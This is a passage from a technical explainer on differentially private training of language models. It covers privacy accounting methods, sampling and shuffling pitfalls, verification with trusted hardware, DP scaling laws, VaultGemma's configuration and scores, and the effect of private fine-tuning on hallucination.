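The last column is the second column times (the third column − 1). The remaining terms are negligible, so A₂₀ = 1.0012408 and its logarithm is 0.0012400. Dividing by 19 gives a Rényi divergence of 0.0000653 per step, about 9,600 times less than the 0.625 of a step without sampling. Over 10,000 steps the divergence adds up to 0.653. The conversion adds ln(100,000)/19 = 11.513/19 = 0.606, so ε = 1.259, which rounds to the published 1.26.

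Other orders give larger values:

| α | Rényi cost of 10,000 steps | Added by the conversion | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.324 | 1.279 | 1.603 |
| 15 | 0.488 | 0.822 | 1.310 |
| 20 | 0.653 | 0.606 | 1.259 |
| 30 | 0.986 | 0.397 | 1.383 |

The minimum is flat, and orders 19 and 21 come within 0.003 of it. With the tighter conversion, the best order is 17 and ε falls to 1.04 for the same run. The model, noise and actual protection are unchanged, so a run reported with the older formula can look about 20% less private than one in a newer paper solely because of the formula.

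The comparison figure of 9.34 comes from the strong composition theorem, which takes only the ε and δ of each step as input. It is possible to reproduce it closely. The textbook formula for Gaussian noise, ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/σ, gives ε = 1.46 at δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a step that uses the record. Sampling multiplies both numbers by roughly q, which leaves ε = 0.0146 per step. Plain addition over 10,000 steps would then give 146. The theorem gives

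√(2T · ln(1/δ′)) · ε + T · ε · (e^ε − 1) = 7.21 + 2.14 = 9.35,

where δ′ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ is the half of δ that the steps themselves have not used.

This calculation understates the ε that the older method gives, because multiplying ε by q is a fair approximation only when ε is small, and here it is 1.46. With the exact rule for sampling, ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), the same calculation gives about 27. The strong composition theorem gives such a loose bound because it reduces each step to its worst plausible loss before adding, whereas Rényi accounting takes into account that such losses are rare.

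Sampling affects ε even more than the choice of accountant does. If all 10,000 steps had used the whole dataset at σ = 4, the same Rényi calculation would give an ε of about 432.

### How the budget grows with the number of epochs

Doubling the epochs doubles the Rényi cost at every order, but it doesn't double ε, since the best order moves down:

| Epochs | Steps | ε, original conversion (best α) | ε, tighter conversion (best α) |
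|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.89 (27) | 0.71 (23) |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.26 (20) | 1.04 (17) |
| 200 | 20,000 | 1.80 (14) | 1.51 (13) |
| 400 | 40,000 | 2.58 (10) | 2.21 (9) |

Each doubling of the number of epochs multiplies ε by a little more than √2 (about 1.41). For 400 epochs, Abadi and colleagues report ε = 2.55, slightly below the 2.58 that the formula gives. Their numerical integration may explain the difference, which is too small to matter. With strong composition, they got ε = 24.22 for the same training.

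The square root follows from the approximation r(α) ≈ q²α/(2σ²). Write a = Tq²/(2σ²) for the run's cost per unit of α. Minimising aα + ln(1/δ)/(α−1) over α gives

ε ≈ a + 2√(a · ln(1/δ)).

In the 2016 example a = 0.03125, so ε ≈ 0.03 + 1.20 = 1.23, close to the exact 1.26. When a is small, the second term dominates. It equals q√(2T ln(1/δ))/σ, so ε is roughly proportional to q and √T and inversely proportional to σ. A run with four times as many steps therefore needs roughly twice the noise to keep the same ε.

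The approximation gets worse as σ shrinks because it replaces e^(1/σ²) − 1 with 1/σ². The replacement is 3% too low at σ = 4, 42% too low at σ = 1, and too low by a factor of five at VaultGemma's σ. The short formula is not suitable for computing a published ε, but it catches gross errors, such as giving the accountant the number of epochs instead of the number of steps.

In this example, ε grows slowly as δ shrinks. With the original conversion, it rises from 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵ to 1.38 at 10⁻⁶ and 1.77 at 10⁻¹⁰. The developer can compute each ε after training from the same Rényi DP values, without using the data again.

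Converting the Rényi guarantee to (ε, δ) before all training is finished overstates the total privacy loss. Suppose a developer trains for 50 epochs, converts to ε = 0.89 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and later trains for another 50 epochs on the same data. Adding the two converted guarantees gives ε = 1.77 at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the Rényi guarantees at each order and converting once gives ε = 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Anyone who may return to a dataset should therefore save the Rényi guarantee at every order, or at least σ, q and T for each stage, not just the final ε.

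### The account assumes the worst case for every example

All these totals are calculated for an example whose clipped gradient has length C whenever it enters a batch. An example with shorter gradients loses less privacy. In a full-batch step, the Rényi divergence is proportional to the square of the clipped gradient's length, so an example with gradients of length C/2 has a quarter of the divergence. Koskela and colleagues analyse how to track the privacy loss of each example separately, which is difficult because the gradients, and therefore the losses, depend on the random outcomes of earlier steps.

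One use of per-example privacy accounts is to stop training on each example once it has used up its own budget, while continuing with the others. Koskela and colleagues found that this filtering reduced accuracy more for some subgroups than for others. This is unsurprising because the examples with the largest gradients use up their budgets first, and these tend to be the hardest for the model to learn.

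Individual accounts are also computed from the private data, so the developer cannot simply publish them. They probably help little in fine-tuning language models with the very small C that Li and colleagues recommend, because if clipping shortens nearly every gradient to exactly C, nearly every example incurs the worst-case privacy loss.

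## Checking that the computed budget fits the run

An accountant computes ε only from the numbers that the developer enters. If the program doesn't draw its batches the way the accountant assumes, or if the developer also uses the private data outside the training steps, the reported ε can be too low even if the formula is correct. A loose accounting method gives a valid ε that is larger than necessary, so the developer adds more noise than the guarantee requires.

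### Shuffled data with Poisson accounting

Most training software shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, so each example enters exactly one batch per epoch. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Many later projects have done the same.

Shuffling can protect an example less than Poisson subsampling does, because the other examples can reveal which batch it is in. Suppose every clipped gradient has length C, and all the others point in the opposite direction to the gradient of Jane's sequence. In units of C, the gradients in each batch of B examples then sum to −B, except in the batch with her sequence, where they sum to −B + 2. If a blank record replaces her sequence, that batch's sum is −B + 1. The batch stands out in both cases, so when the noise is small, an attacker can find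 it and the random order gives no protection. Under Poisson subsampling, the other examples enter each batch independently of hers, so they don't reveal which batches it is in.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) used this construction to calculate a lower bound on ε for one epoch of shuffled training. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) took the settings of published image models and measured how well an attacker could tell whether a record was in the training data. The first two rows of the table are calculations at δ = 10⁻⁶, and the last two are measurements at δ = 10⁻⁵.

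| Run | σ | Steps per epoch | Epochs | ε with Poisson accounting | ε with shuffling, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.96 | 10.99 |
| Calculated | 1.3 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.26 |
| Places-365 photographs | 1.0 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.0 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

At σ = 0.5, processing the data in a fixed order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection at that noise level. The gap nearly disappears in the CIFAR-10 run, which uses a lot of noise and few batches per epoch.

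These measurements assume a very strong attacker who chooses the gradients of all the other records, which would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues also tried an attacker who controls only one gradient per batch. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1, this attack gave a lower bound on ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Large batches therefore make the problem harder to exploit, but the stated ε is still false because the guarantee is supposed to hold against the strongest attacker.

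Incomplete shuffling is worse, as when a program shuffles only within a small buffer because the dataset does not fit in memory, or splits the data into batches and then shuffles only the order of the batches. When the claimed ε was 0.1, the audits measured an actual ε of at least 0.29 for the first method and at least 1.00 for the second. Annamalai and colleagues found these variations in 2.6% of public code repositories for non-private training, which developers often adapt for private training.

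A developer who has to shuffle can still report a valid ε, because Chua, Ghazi and colleagues show that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order. Over E epochs, a fixed order gives the same privacy as a single full-batch step with noise multiplier σ/√E, which has an exact formula. However, the resulting ε is much larger. For the 2016 example with σ = 4 and 100 epochs, it is 13.2, compared with 1.26 under Poisson subsampling. For four epochs with the noise of *VaultGemma*, it would be about 25 instead of 2.

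Poisson subsampling is usually the better choice when the data pipeline allows it. In experiments by Chua, Kumar and colleagues, Poisson subsampling gave better models than shuffling at small ε, even when they used only a lower bound for the privacy loss of shuffling.

Newer sampling methods are meant to combine the advantages of both. In random allocation, the program assigns each example to a fixed number of steps, uniformly at random and independently of the others. With one step per epoch, every example takes part exactly once, as in shuffling, but its position can no longer be inferred from the positions of the others. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the error rates of the best attack against this scheme. Recent work has also produced efficient numerical accountants for it. Batch sizes still vary, so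 the program must pad or truncate batches.

### A lower limit on the noise

In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) ask how small σ can be before the guarantee becomes weak. They consider one epoch of shuffled training with M steps. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows the batch sizes and the sum of all other clipped gradients in each batch. They use zero-out adjacency and assume that the protected gradient reaches the full length C and M divides the number of records.

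Their attack is simple. For each step, the attacker subtracts the known gradients and measures how far the remainder points along the protected record's gradient. A record in the data raises one of these M measurements by 1/σ standard deviations. The largest of M pure noise draws is typically at most about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so the record stands out if σ is below

1/√(2 ln M).

For M = 10,000 the threshold is 0.23. Below it, the attacker can detect at least half of the members while wrongly flagging at most about 9% of non-members. Ertan and van Dijk measure this advantage by the separation κ, the largest distance between the curve of the attacker's best possible error rates and the line for random guessing. Their theorem states that either σ is at least the threshold or

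κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)),

which is 0.32 for M = 10,000. For Poisson subsampling at a rate of 1/M, the same result holds with this bound on κ multiplied by 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

The theorem shows that noise below the threshold is unsafe, but exceeding the threshold does not guarantee safety. For an image dataset of 50,000 records and batches of 128, the threshold is 0.29, and noise at exactly that level gives a true ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch. VaultGemma's threshold would be about 0.22, and its σ of 0.61 is well above that.

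The evidence that this noise ruins accuracy is less convincing. In the experiments, an image classifier trained for 10 epochs with batches of 128 fell from 80.1% to 40.4% accuracy. With batches of 512, it fell from 70.5% to 59.8%, although σ was slightly higher. The harm depends on the ratio of noise to batch size, which the theorem does not limit. Ertan and van Dijk also chose the optimiser settings without noise and kept them for private training, which probably made the losses larger.

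### Where Rényi accounting overstates ε

VaultGemma's published ε of at most 2.0 comes from a PLD accountant. Rényi accounting gives a much larger ε for the same run.

The calculation needs the sampling rate q, which depends on the unpublished number of sequences. The estimate from the token count is 12.7 billion. If the team set δ to one over the number of sequences, there were 9.1 billion. For σ = 0.6143, 100,000 steps and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the formulas from the last section give these illustrative results:

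| Sequences | q | Rényi cost of the run at α = 7 | Added by the conversion | ε at α = 7 | ε at α = 7, tighter conversion | ε at α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 billion | 4.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.36 | 21 |
| 9.1 billion | 5.70 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.064 | 3.82 | 3.89 | 3.41 | 264 |

Almost all of ε at order 7 comes from the conversion term, ln(1/δ)/6. A higher order would reduce this term, but the Rényi divergence term increases sharply at order 8. Using fractional orders between 7 and 8 lowers the computed ε values by at most about 0.15.

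The explosion comes from extremely rare events. At order 8, steps in which the batch contains the sequence and the noise lies about 11 standard deviations in the direction of the sequence's gradient dominate the average of e^(7Z). Such a step would occur about once in 10²⁹ runs, a probability far below a δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues report a similar gap for Poisson subsampling in their example with σ = 0.5, where Rényi accounting gives ε < 3.43 and PLD accounting gives ε < 1.96. The gap is much smaller with more noise. For the 2016 example with σ = 4, a Gaussian approximation puts the exact ε at about 0.95, compared with 1.04 from the tighter Rényi conversion.

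### How PLD accounting avoids the problem

A PLD accountant compares the same two one-dimensional distributions as Rényi accounting. It then works in four steps:

1. Divide the possible values of the privacy loss Z into a fine grid and compute the probability of each value for one training step, rounding so that any error overstates the loss.
2. Combine the steps by convolution, the operation that gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. A fast Fourier transform does this quickly even for 100,000 steps.
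3. For the chosen ε, average max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) over the total loss, which gives δ exactly except for the rounding.
4. Repeat with the two datasets swapped and keep the larger δ.

The method is valid even though real training steps depend on each other, because the two distributions form a dominating pair, meaning they are at least as easy to tell apart as any two outcomes a real step could produce. Chua, Kumar and colleagues state a rule from earlier work that dominating pairs for single steps combine into a dominating pair for the whole run.

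For VaultGemma, the calculation can be done roughly by hand. If there are 9.1 billion sequences, each one enters about 5.7 batches over the run. The total privacy loss exceeds 2 almost only when, in one of those batches, the noise lies more than 6.3 standard deviations in the direction of the sequence's gradient. The probability of that is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per batch, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the run. Most of these losses are only slightly above 2, and the exact condition counts them at about a fifth of their probability on average. This gives δ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to the published value.

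With 12.7 billion sequences, the same method gives ε of about 1.7 at the published δ. The published ε of 2.0 fits a dataset of 9 to 10 billion sequences better. This inference relies on rounded figures, and the team could settle it by publishing the number of sequences.

PLD accounting is the better default for language models because large batches allow a small σ, where Rényi accounting is weakest. When δ is near 10⁻¹⁰, the developer should check that the probability the software cuts off at the ends of the grid is much smaller than δ. Rényi accounting is still useful for checking results by hand and for methods with no known dominating pair.

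### Tuning on private data

Developers usually train more than once. Suppose a developer trains 20 models on the private data with different learning rates, publishes the best one and reports the ε of that run. The choice of model depends on the private data, so the privacy accounting should include all 20 runs. If each run uses the settings of the 2016 example, adding their Rényi divergence bounds gives ε = 6.1, compared with 1.26 for a single run.

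Papernot and Steinke, in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021), show that this sum is often too pessimistic when the developer publishes only the winner. In their method, the program draws the number of trials at random, picks settings at random for each one and releases only the best result. If the number of trials follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the Rényi cost at order α rises from R to

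R + m·δ₁ + ln(m)/(α − 1).

Here δ₁ is the δ of a single run at a small ε₁ that satisfies e^(ε₁) ≤ 1 + 1/(α − 1). With an average of 20 trials, the total ε in the 2016 example is about 3. Tuning then uses more privacy budget than one run but much less than 20 runs.

The method requires every trial to be differentially private. If the developer computes the score that ranks the models from private records, that score must be differentially private too. Papernot and Steinke also show that choosing settings with non-private training can leak private information, even if the final run uses DP-SGD. Developers can avoid these problems by tuning on similar public data, which adds nothing to the privacy loss.

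The VaultGemma team chose the model's training settings with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from model size, number of steps and noise. To fit it, they trained each test configuration with seven learning rates. The published ε covers the final run of 100,000 steps. If the test runs used the same data, a complete privacy accounting would include them, although choosing a few settings from them probably reveals very little about any one sequence.

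### The tokenizer

A tokenizer's vocabulary can also depend on private text. The software that builds it selects frequent strings, so a name or internal project code that appears thousands of times may become a single token, and anyone who downloads the model can read it in the vocabulary.

VaultGemma uses the same non-private tokenizer as Google's earlier Gemma models, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. The tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so no phone number can become a token. The privacy risk from a web-scale vocabulary is low, because a string must occur many times to enter it. A hospital that builds a new tokenizer from its own patient notes faces a higher risk, which it can avoid by using an existing public tokenizer.

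### Errors in the code

Using a batch twice is harder to notice than leaving out the noise. Some developers take two optimiser steps on the same batch to save data-loading time. If the accountant counts only one step, ε is too low. Counting two steps is still wrong, because the accounting is based on a new batch being drawn for each step. With a repeated batch, Jane's sequence is in both steps or in neither, and the attacker can average the two noisy sums. The two steps are equivalent to one step with noise multiplier σ/√2.

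The extra privacy loss from reusing a batch depends strongly on σ. For small q, the Rényi divergence of a step is approximately proportional to e^(1/σ²) − 1. Using a batch twice therefore gives only about 3% more divergence than two separate draws at σ = 4, but 7.6 times as much at VaultGemma's σ.

The noise must also be unpredictable. Developers often fix the random seed to make a run reproducible, but anyone who learns the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it from the updates. Keeping a 32-bit seed secret is not enough, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible values and an attacker with two successive checkpoints can try them all. The program should use a cryptographic random number generator with a long secret seed.

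Even a good random number generator produces Gaussian noise only approximately, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The lowest digits of a noisy sum can therefore reveal something about the sum before noise was added. Methods such as the discrete Gaussian of Canonne and colleagues avoid this problem, but most DP-SGD code uses ordinary floating-point noise.

Some errors are visible in the program's internal logs:

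- If every batch has exactly the same number of real examples, the program is probably shuffling.
- The logged number of updates, including any that the program repeated after a crash, should match the number that the developer gave the accountant.
- The sampling rate should use the size of the dataset after filtering and the batch size across all machines, since the batch on a single machine would make q much too small.

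Audits can expose further bugs by attacking the trained model or the training run.

### Proving to outsiders that the noise was added

All these checks require access to the code and the logs. An outsider usually has only the developer's word, and the developer has a reason to cheat, since less noise gives a better model. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that hides its memory from the machine's owner, can provide evidence by proving cryptographically which program it is running.

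*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses this hardware to train language models for its Android keyboard. Google Research announced the system on 2 October 2026 in a post of the same title. In the earlier system, phones computed updates themselves, and nobody outside Google could check what its servers did with them.

In the new system, each phone encrypts its training data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. Before uploading, the phone checks that this policy appears in a public log. The service that holds the decryption keys releases them only to trusted hardware running a listed program. The policy contains the Python program itself, so outsiders can read how it clips, adds noise and limits the privacy budget.

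After a crash, the hardware prevents the program from restarting at a round before the last published checkpoint, because repeating a published round with fresh noise would give an observer two noisy versions of the same data. For example, if the program published a checkpoint after round 200 and failed in round 206, it can resume from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier round.

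Collecting the data before training also reduces the noise. In the old system, the server had to use whichever phones were available, and a phone could take part in up to 8 of 5,000 rounds. The new program can plan the whole schedule, which reduced the maximum to 3 and increased the minimum gap between uses of the same phone's data from 561 rounds to 1,822. This lowered the noise multiplier required for the same privacy level from 9.54 to 5.16.

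Google states these guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a form of Rényi privacy in which the Rényi divergence at every order α is at most ρα. The new English model has ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous production model. Google describes this as a budget three times smaller, but ε at δ = 10⁻⁸ falls from about 7.5 to 4.2 per device, less than a factor of two.

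The team compared the models in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of suggestions that users changed stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs inside the trusted hardware, and they acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security weaknesses. The log proves which program ran, but someone still has to check that program for mistakes.

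In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider a company that already holds the data and wants to train on ordinary GPUs. Running all the training inside a trusted CPU was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower on their language-model tasks, so they let the untrusted GPU compute and clip the gradients, while the trusted CPU adds the noise and keeps the official copy of the model.

The GPU could still send forged gradients that push the model towards a non-private one. To detect this, the CPU recomputes a random 10% of the steps, and it chooses whether to check a step only after the GPU has committed to its answer. A company that cheats on 50 steps escapes every check with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training.

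GPUs and CPUs round numbers differently even when nobody is cheating, so the CPU's check has to allow small discrepancies. A cheat could hide many small changes within that tolerance, so the protocol adds up the discrepancies on the checked steps and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit.

Ge and colleagues argue that forging fewer than 50 steps is not worthwhile. In their tests, 50 forged steps improved most models by less than one percentage point, and membership attacks did no better than against honestly trained models. However, those forgeries aimed to improve the model rather than expose anyone's record. The noise hides one example's share of the averaged gradient, which is at most C/B, but a forged average can have length C. With a batch of 1,000, an insider could make one person's record 1,000 times more visible in a single step, and the check would miss that step nine times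 out of ten.

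## Training from scratch: model size, batch size and resulting quality

A developer who trains a language model from scratch has a limited amount of computation to divide among the size of the model, the size of the batches and the number of steps. The usual estimate of the cost, in arithmetic operations, is

compute = 6 · M · B · S · T,

where M is the number of parameters, B the number of sequences in a batch, S the sequence length in tokens and T the number of steps. On a fixed budget, doubling the model means halving one of the other three.

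Without privacy, halving the batch size B and doubling the number of steps T gives about the same model, up to a critical batch size. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training a model with M parameters then takes 120 · M² operations, so a budget of 10²² operations suits a model of about nine billion parameters.

Batch size matters in DP-SGD because it helps determine the noise-batch ratio, which is σ divided by the batch size. For a run like VaultGemma's, a batch 500 times larger needs a σ only about 1.5 times larger, so the ratio falls by a factor of about 330. On a fixed compute budget, a larger batch requires a smaller model or fewer training steps.

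### Measuring the trade-off without private runs

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how to divide the budget. They trained BERT models of seven sizes, from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. BERT, a masked language model, fills in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides and is not designed to generate passages. Every batch held 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, and the runs lasted up to 128,000 steps, slightly less than one pass over the data. They clipped each example's gradient and tried 18 noise-batch ratios, from 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) down to 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001), and also trained without noise.

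None of these runs had a target ε. McKenna and colleagues assumed that the loss depends on the model size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, and that it makes little difference which batch size and σ produce that ratio. A run with a batch size of 1,024 sequences and a ratio of 2⁻¹⁶ can then stand in for one with a batch size of 100,000 and σ = 1.5. To predict the loss of a proposed configuration, they used an accountant to find the ratio that ε, δ, the dataset size, B and T require, and then interpolated between the measured losses. They could therefore use one set of experiments to estimate the loss at batch sizes far too large for them to run.

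The assumption is only approximately true. At a ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, the smallest model reached a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192, although larger batches should do at least as well. McKenna and colleagues ruled out the learning rate as the cause and found the same pattern in separate training code, but could not explain it. Across batch sizes from 512 to 8,192, the loss varied by only about 0.09, so a batch of 1,024 is a reasonable substitute for a large one.

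A second problem is that the models saw new text at every step, while many of the predicted runs would reuse text, especially those on small datasets. With ten million sequences and ε = 4, for example, the best predicted run passes over the data about 240 times. Repeated text probably teaches a model less than new text, so the predicted losses for small datasets are likely too low.

### Smaller models and larger batches

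At 10²² operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, good configurations usually process between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 recommended for non-private training. The best ratio changes slowly as ε rises. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, it behaves more like the ratio for ε = 1 than the ratio for training without noise.

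McKenna and colleagues compared their choices with three plausible ways to spend 10¹⁹ operations on ten million sequences:

| Model | Parameters | Steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 335 million | 7,500 | 1,295 |
| BERT Medium | 41 million | 5,000 | 15,879 |
| BERT Tiny | 4.5 million | 2,500 | 283,061 |

The first is close to what the non-private rule suggests, and it gave very poor models at most values of ε. The third is what an expert in differential privacy might pick. A configuration chosen with the scaling law matched the best of the three with 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, a fivefold saving. Compared with BERT Large alone, the saving exceeded 100-fold, but few people experienced with DP-SGD would choose BERT Large.

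The optimum is also broad, with many combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps coming within 1% of the lowest loss. Batch size has the strongest effect. Among near-equal choices, McKenna and colleagues prefer the smaller model because it takes less compute to run after training.

Runs with nearly the same loss and the same stated ε can still differ in how well they resist attack. McKenna and colleagues varied the batch size for three model and compute budgets, recalibrating the noise each time to keep ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸. A membership attacker's potential advantage changed substantially while the loss barely changed. Beyond a certain batch size, both got worse. Developers should therefore compare the full (ε, δ) curve for each candidate batch size before choosing one.

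### When more compute stops helping

Without privacy, a developer with more compute can train a larger model on more text and expect a lower loss. With a fixed private dataset and a fixed ε, the loss stops improving at some point. This table gives the points where McKenna and colleagues predict that this happens, with the best configuration at each:

| Sequences | ε | Compute | Parameters | Steps | Batch size | Loss |
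|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 3.73 |
| 10⁷ | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 2.81 |
| 10⁷ | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 70 million | 12,000 | 740,000 | 2.15 |
| 10⁸ | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 | 2.26 |
| 10⁸ | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 1.66 |

These limits are approximate. McKenna and colleagues put the limit for 10⁸ sequences and ε = 1 at about 10²⁰ operations in their main text, but their detailed results give a figure fifty times as large.

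The accounting explains why there is a limit. While σ is below about 1, a larger batch needs only slightly more noise. Once σ is well above 1, it has to grow in proportion to the batch, and the noise-batch ratio stops falling. If N is the number of sequences and μ the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy that corresponds to the chosen ε and δ, the ratio cannot fall much below

√T/(μN).

For 10⁸ sequences, 58,000 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, μ is about 0.2 and the floor on the ratio of noise multiplier to batch size is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times VaultGemma's ratio. Once training reaches this floor, extra compute can only go toward more steps, which raise the floor, or more parameters, each of which receives noise.

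Training on ten times as many sequences lowers the floor tenfold. For the same reduction at a fixed dataset size, μ must rise tenfold, from about 0.2 to about 2, which means raising ε from 1 to between 12 and 13. The table is roughly consistent with this, since 10⁷ sequences at ε = 16 give a slightly lower loss than 10⁸ sequences at ε = 1. A developer who can collect more data should do that before weakening the privacy guarantee.

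McKenna and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that the batch size at which returns diminish grows roughly in proportion to N√(ε/T). In the table, the best batch size is within about a factor of two of N√(ε/T). For VaultGemma, N√(ε/T) is around 40 million sequences, 80 times the batch that Google used. VaultGemma was therefore limited by compute, and a larger batch would have lowered its noise considerably at the same ε.

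### VaultGemma's configuration and scores

A law fitted to masked models does not automatically hold for a generative one, so the *VaultGemma* team refitted it. They fitted a parabola to each configuration's final losses at seven learning rates, and its lowest point gave the estimated best rate. They also ran five training lengths per configuration and fitted

L = E + A/T^α,

where L is the loss after T steps and E, A and α are constants. E is the loss that the configuration would approach with unlimited steps. The fitted curves let them predict the loss for run lengths that they had not tried.

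Google had decided on a model with a billion parameters, so the law served mainly to set the total compute and to divide it among batch size, steps and sequence length. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens because this freed compute for larger batches. They ended up with this configuration:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1 billion, in 26 layers |
| Sequence length | 1,024 tokens |
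| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Guarantee per sequence | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hardware | 2,048 TPU chips |

The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence for the method, although it tests the law at only one point.

By the formula at the start of this section, training VaultGemma took about 3 × 10²³ operations and processed 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. Under the non-private rule, the same compute would suit a model of about 50 billion parameters. VaultGemma ties its input and output embeddings, and some implementations of ghost clipping omit a term from the gradient norm in that case. The team computed each example's gradient in full, so this error does not arise.

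The team compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions with multiple-choice answers, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage, and TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer to a trivia question itself. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

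| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google's comparison with non-private models from about five years earlier is fair on average but a little generous to VaultGemma. GPT-2 was clearly ahead on HellaSwag, where guessing would score 25%. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, VaultGemma's 26.45% is close to guessing. Google lists GPT-2 at 39.78% on that test, which looks like an error because it is higher than even Gemma 3 1B's 38.31%. The HellaSwag setup is also somewhat uncertain, because Google's model card lists ten worked examples in the prompt and the technical report lists none.

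VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 1B most on TriviaQA, where it answered just over a quarter as many questions correctly. TriviaQA depends on recalling specific facts, and noise makes it harder to learn anything that appears in few sequences.

When it was released in September 2025, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. No developer appears to have released a larger or better one since. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used it as the example of private training at production scale.

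### Private training and false statements

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training makes models state more falsehoods. They count a claim as a hallucination if the training data does not support it.

Their first experiment fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters whose pretraining data ends in 2020. The new material consisted of 231 Wikipedia articles on science and 124 on artificial intelligence, nearly all chosen because they were too recent for GPT-J to have seen. The team mixed these with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, because DP-SGD needs large batches. To save memory, they trained only small matrices added to the original weights. Each model then wrote articles from their titles alone. A second language model split these articles into single claims and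 checked each claim against the real article. The scores are the average percentage of supported claims:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private fine-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both topics. The differences are small, and the one for AI articles at ε = 16 was not significant when the team compared topic by topic. But ordinary fine-tuning had raised the scores by only four or five points, and private fine-tuning lost most of that gain. At ε = 8, the model was no more accurate on the AI articles than before fine-tuning.

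The effect was larger in the human ratings. Computer science graduate students rated claims from 30 AI articles, and both models had scored well in automatic evaluation on half of these articles. In that half, the students found 54% of the ordinary model's claims supported by the source, compared with 32% for the model trained at ε = 16. In the other half, the rates were 19% and 9%. The automatic checker's results often differed from the students' ratings of whether a source supported a claim, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

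The private models' text contained more errors than the ordinary model's, even though it often had lower perplexity, a measure of fluency. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning spread the probability of the next token over more candidates, which makes wrong words more likely to be chosen. They found no significant loss of accuracy on topics that GPT-J had already learned in pretraining.

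They repeated the test on models that developers had trained from scratch. None of these models received fine-tuning, and the last column covers 250 older Wikipedia articles:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
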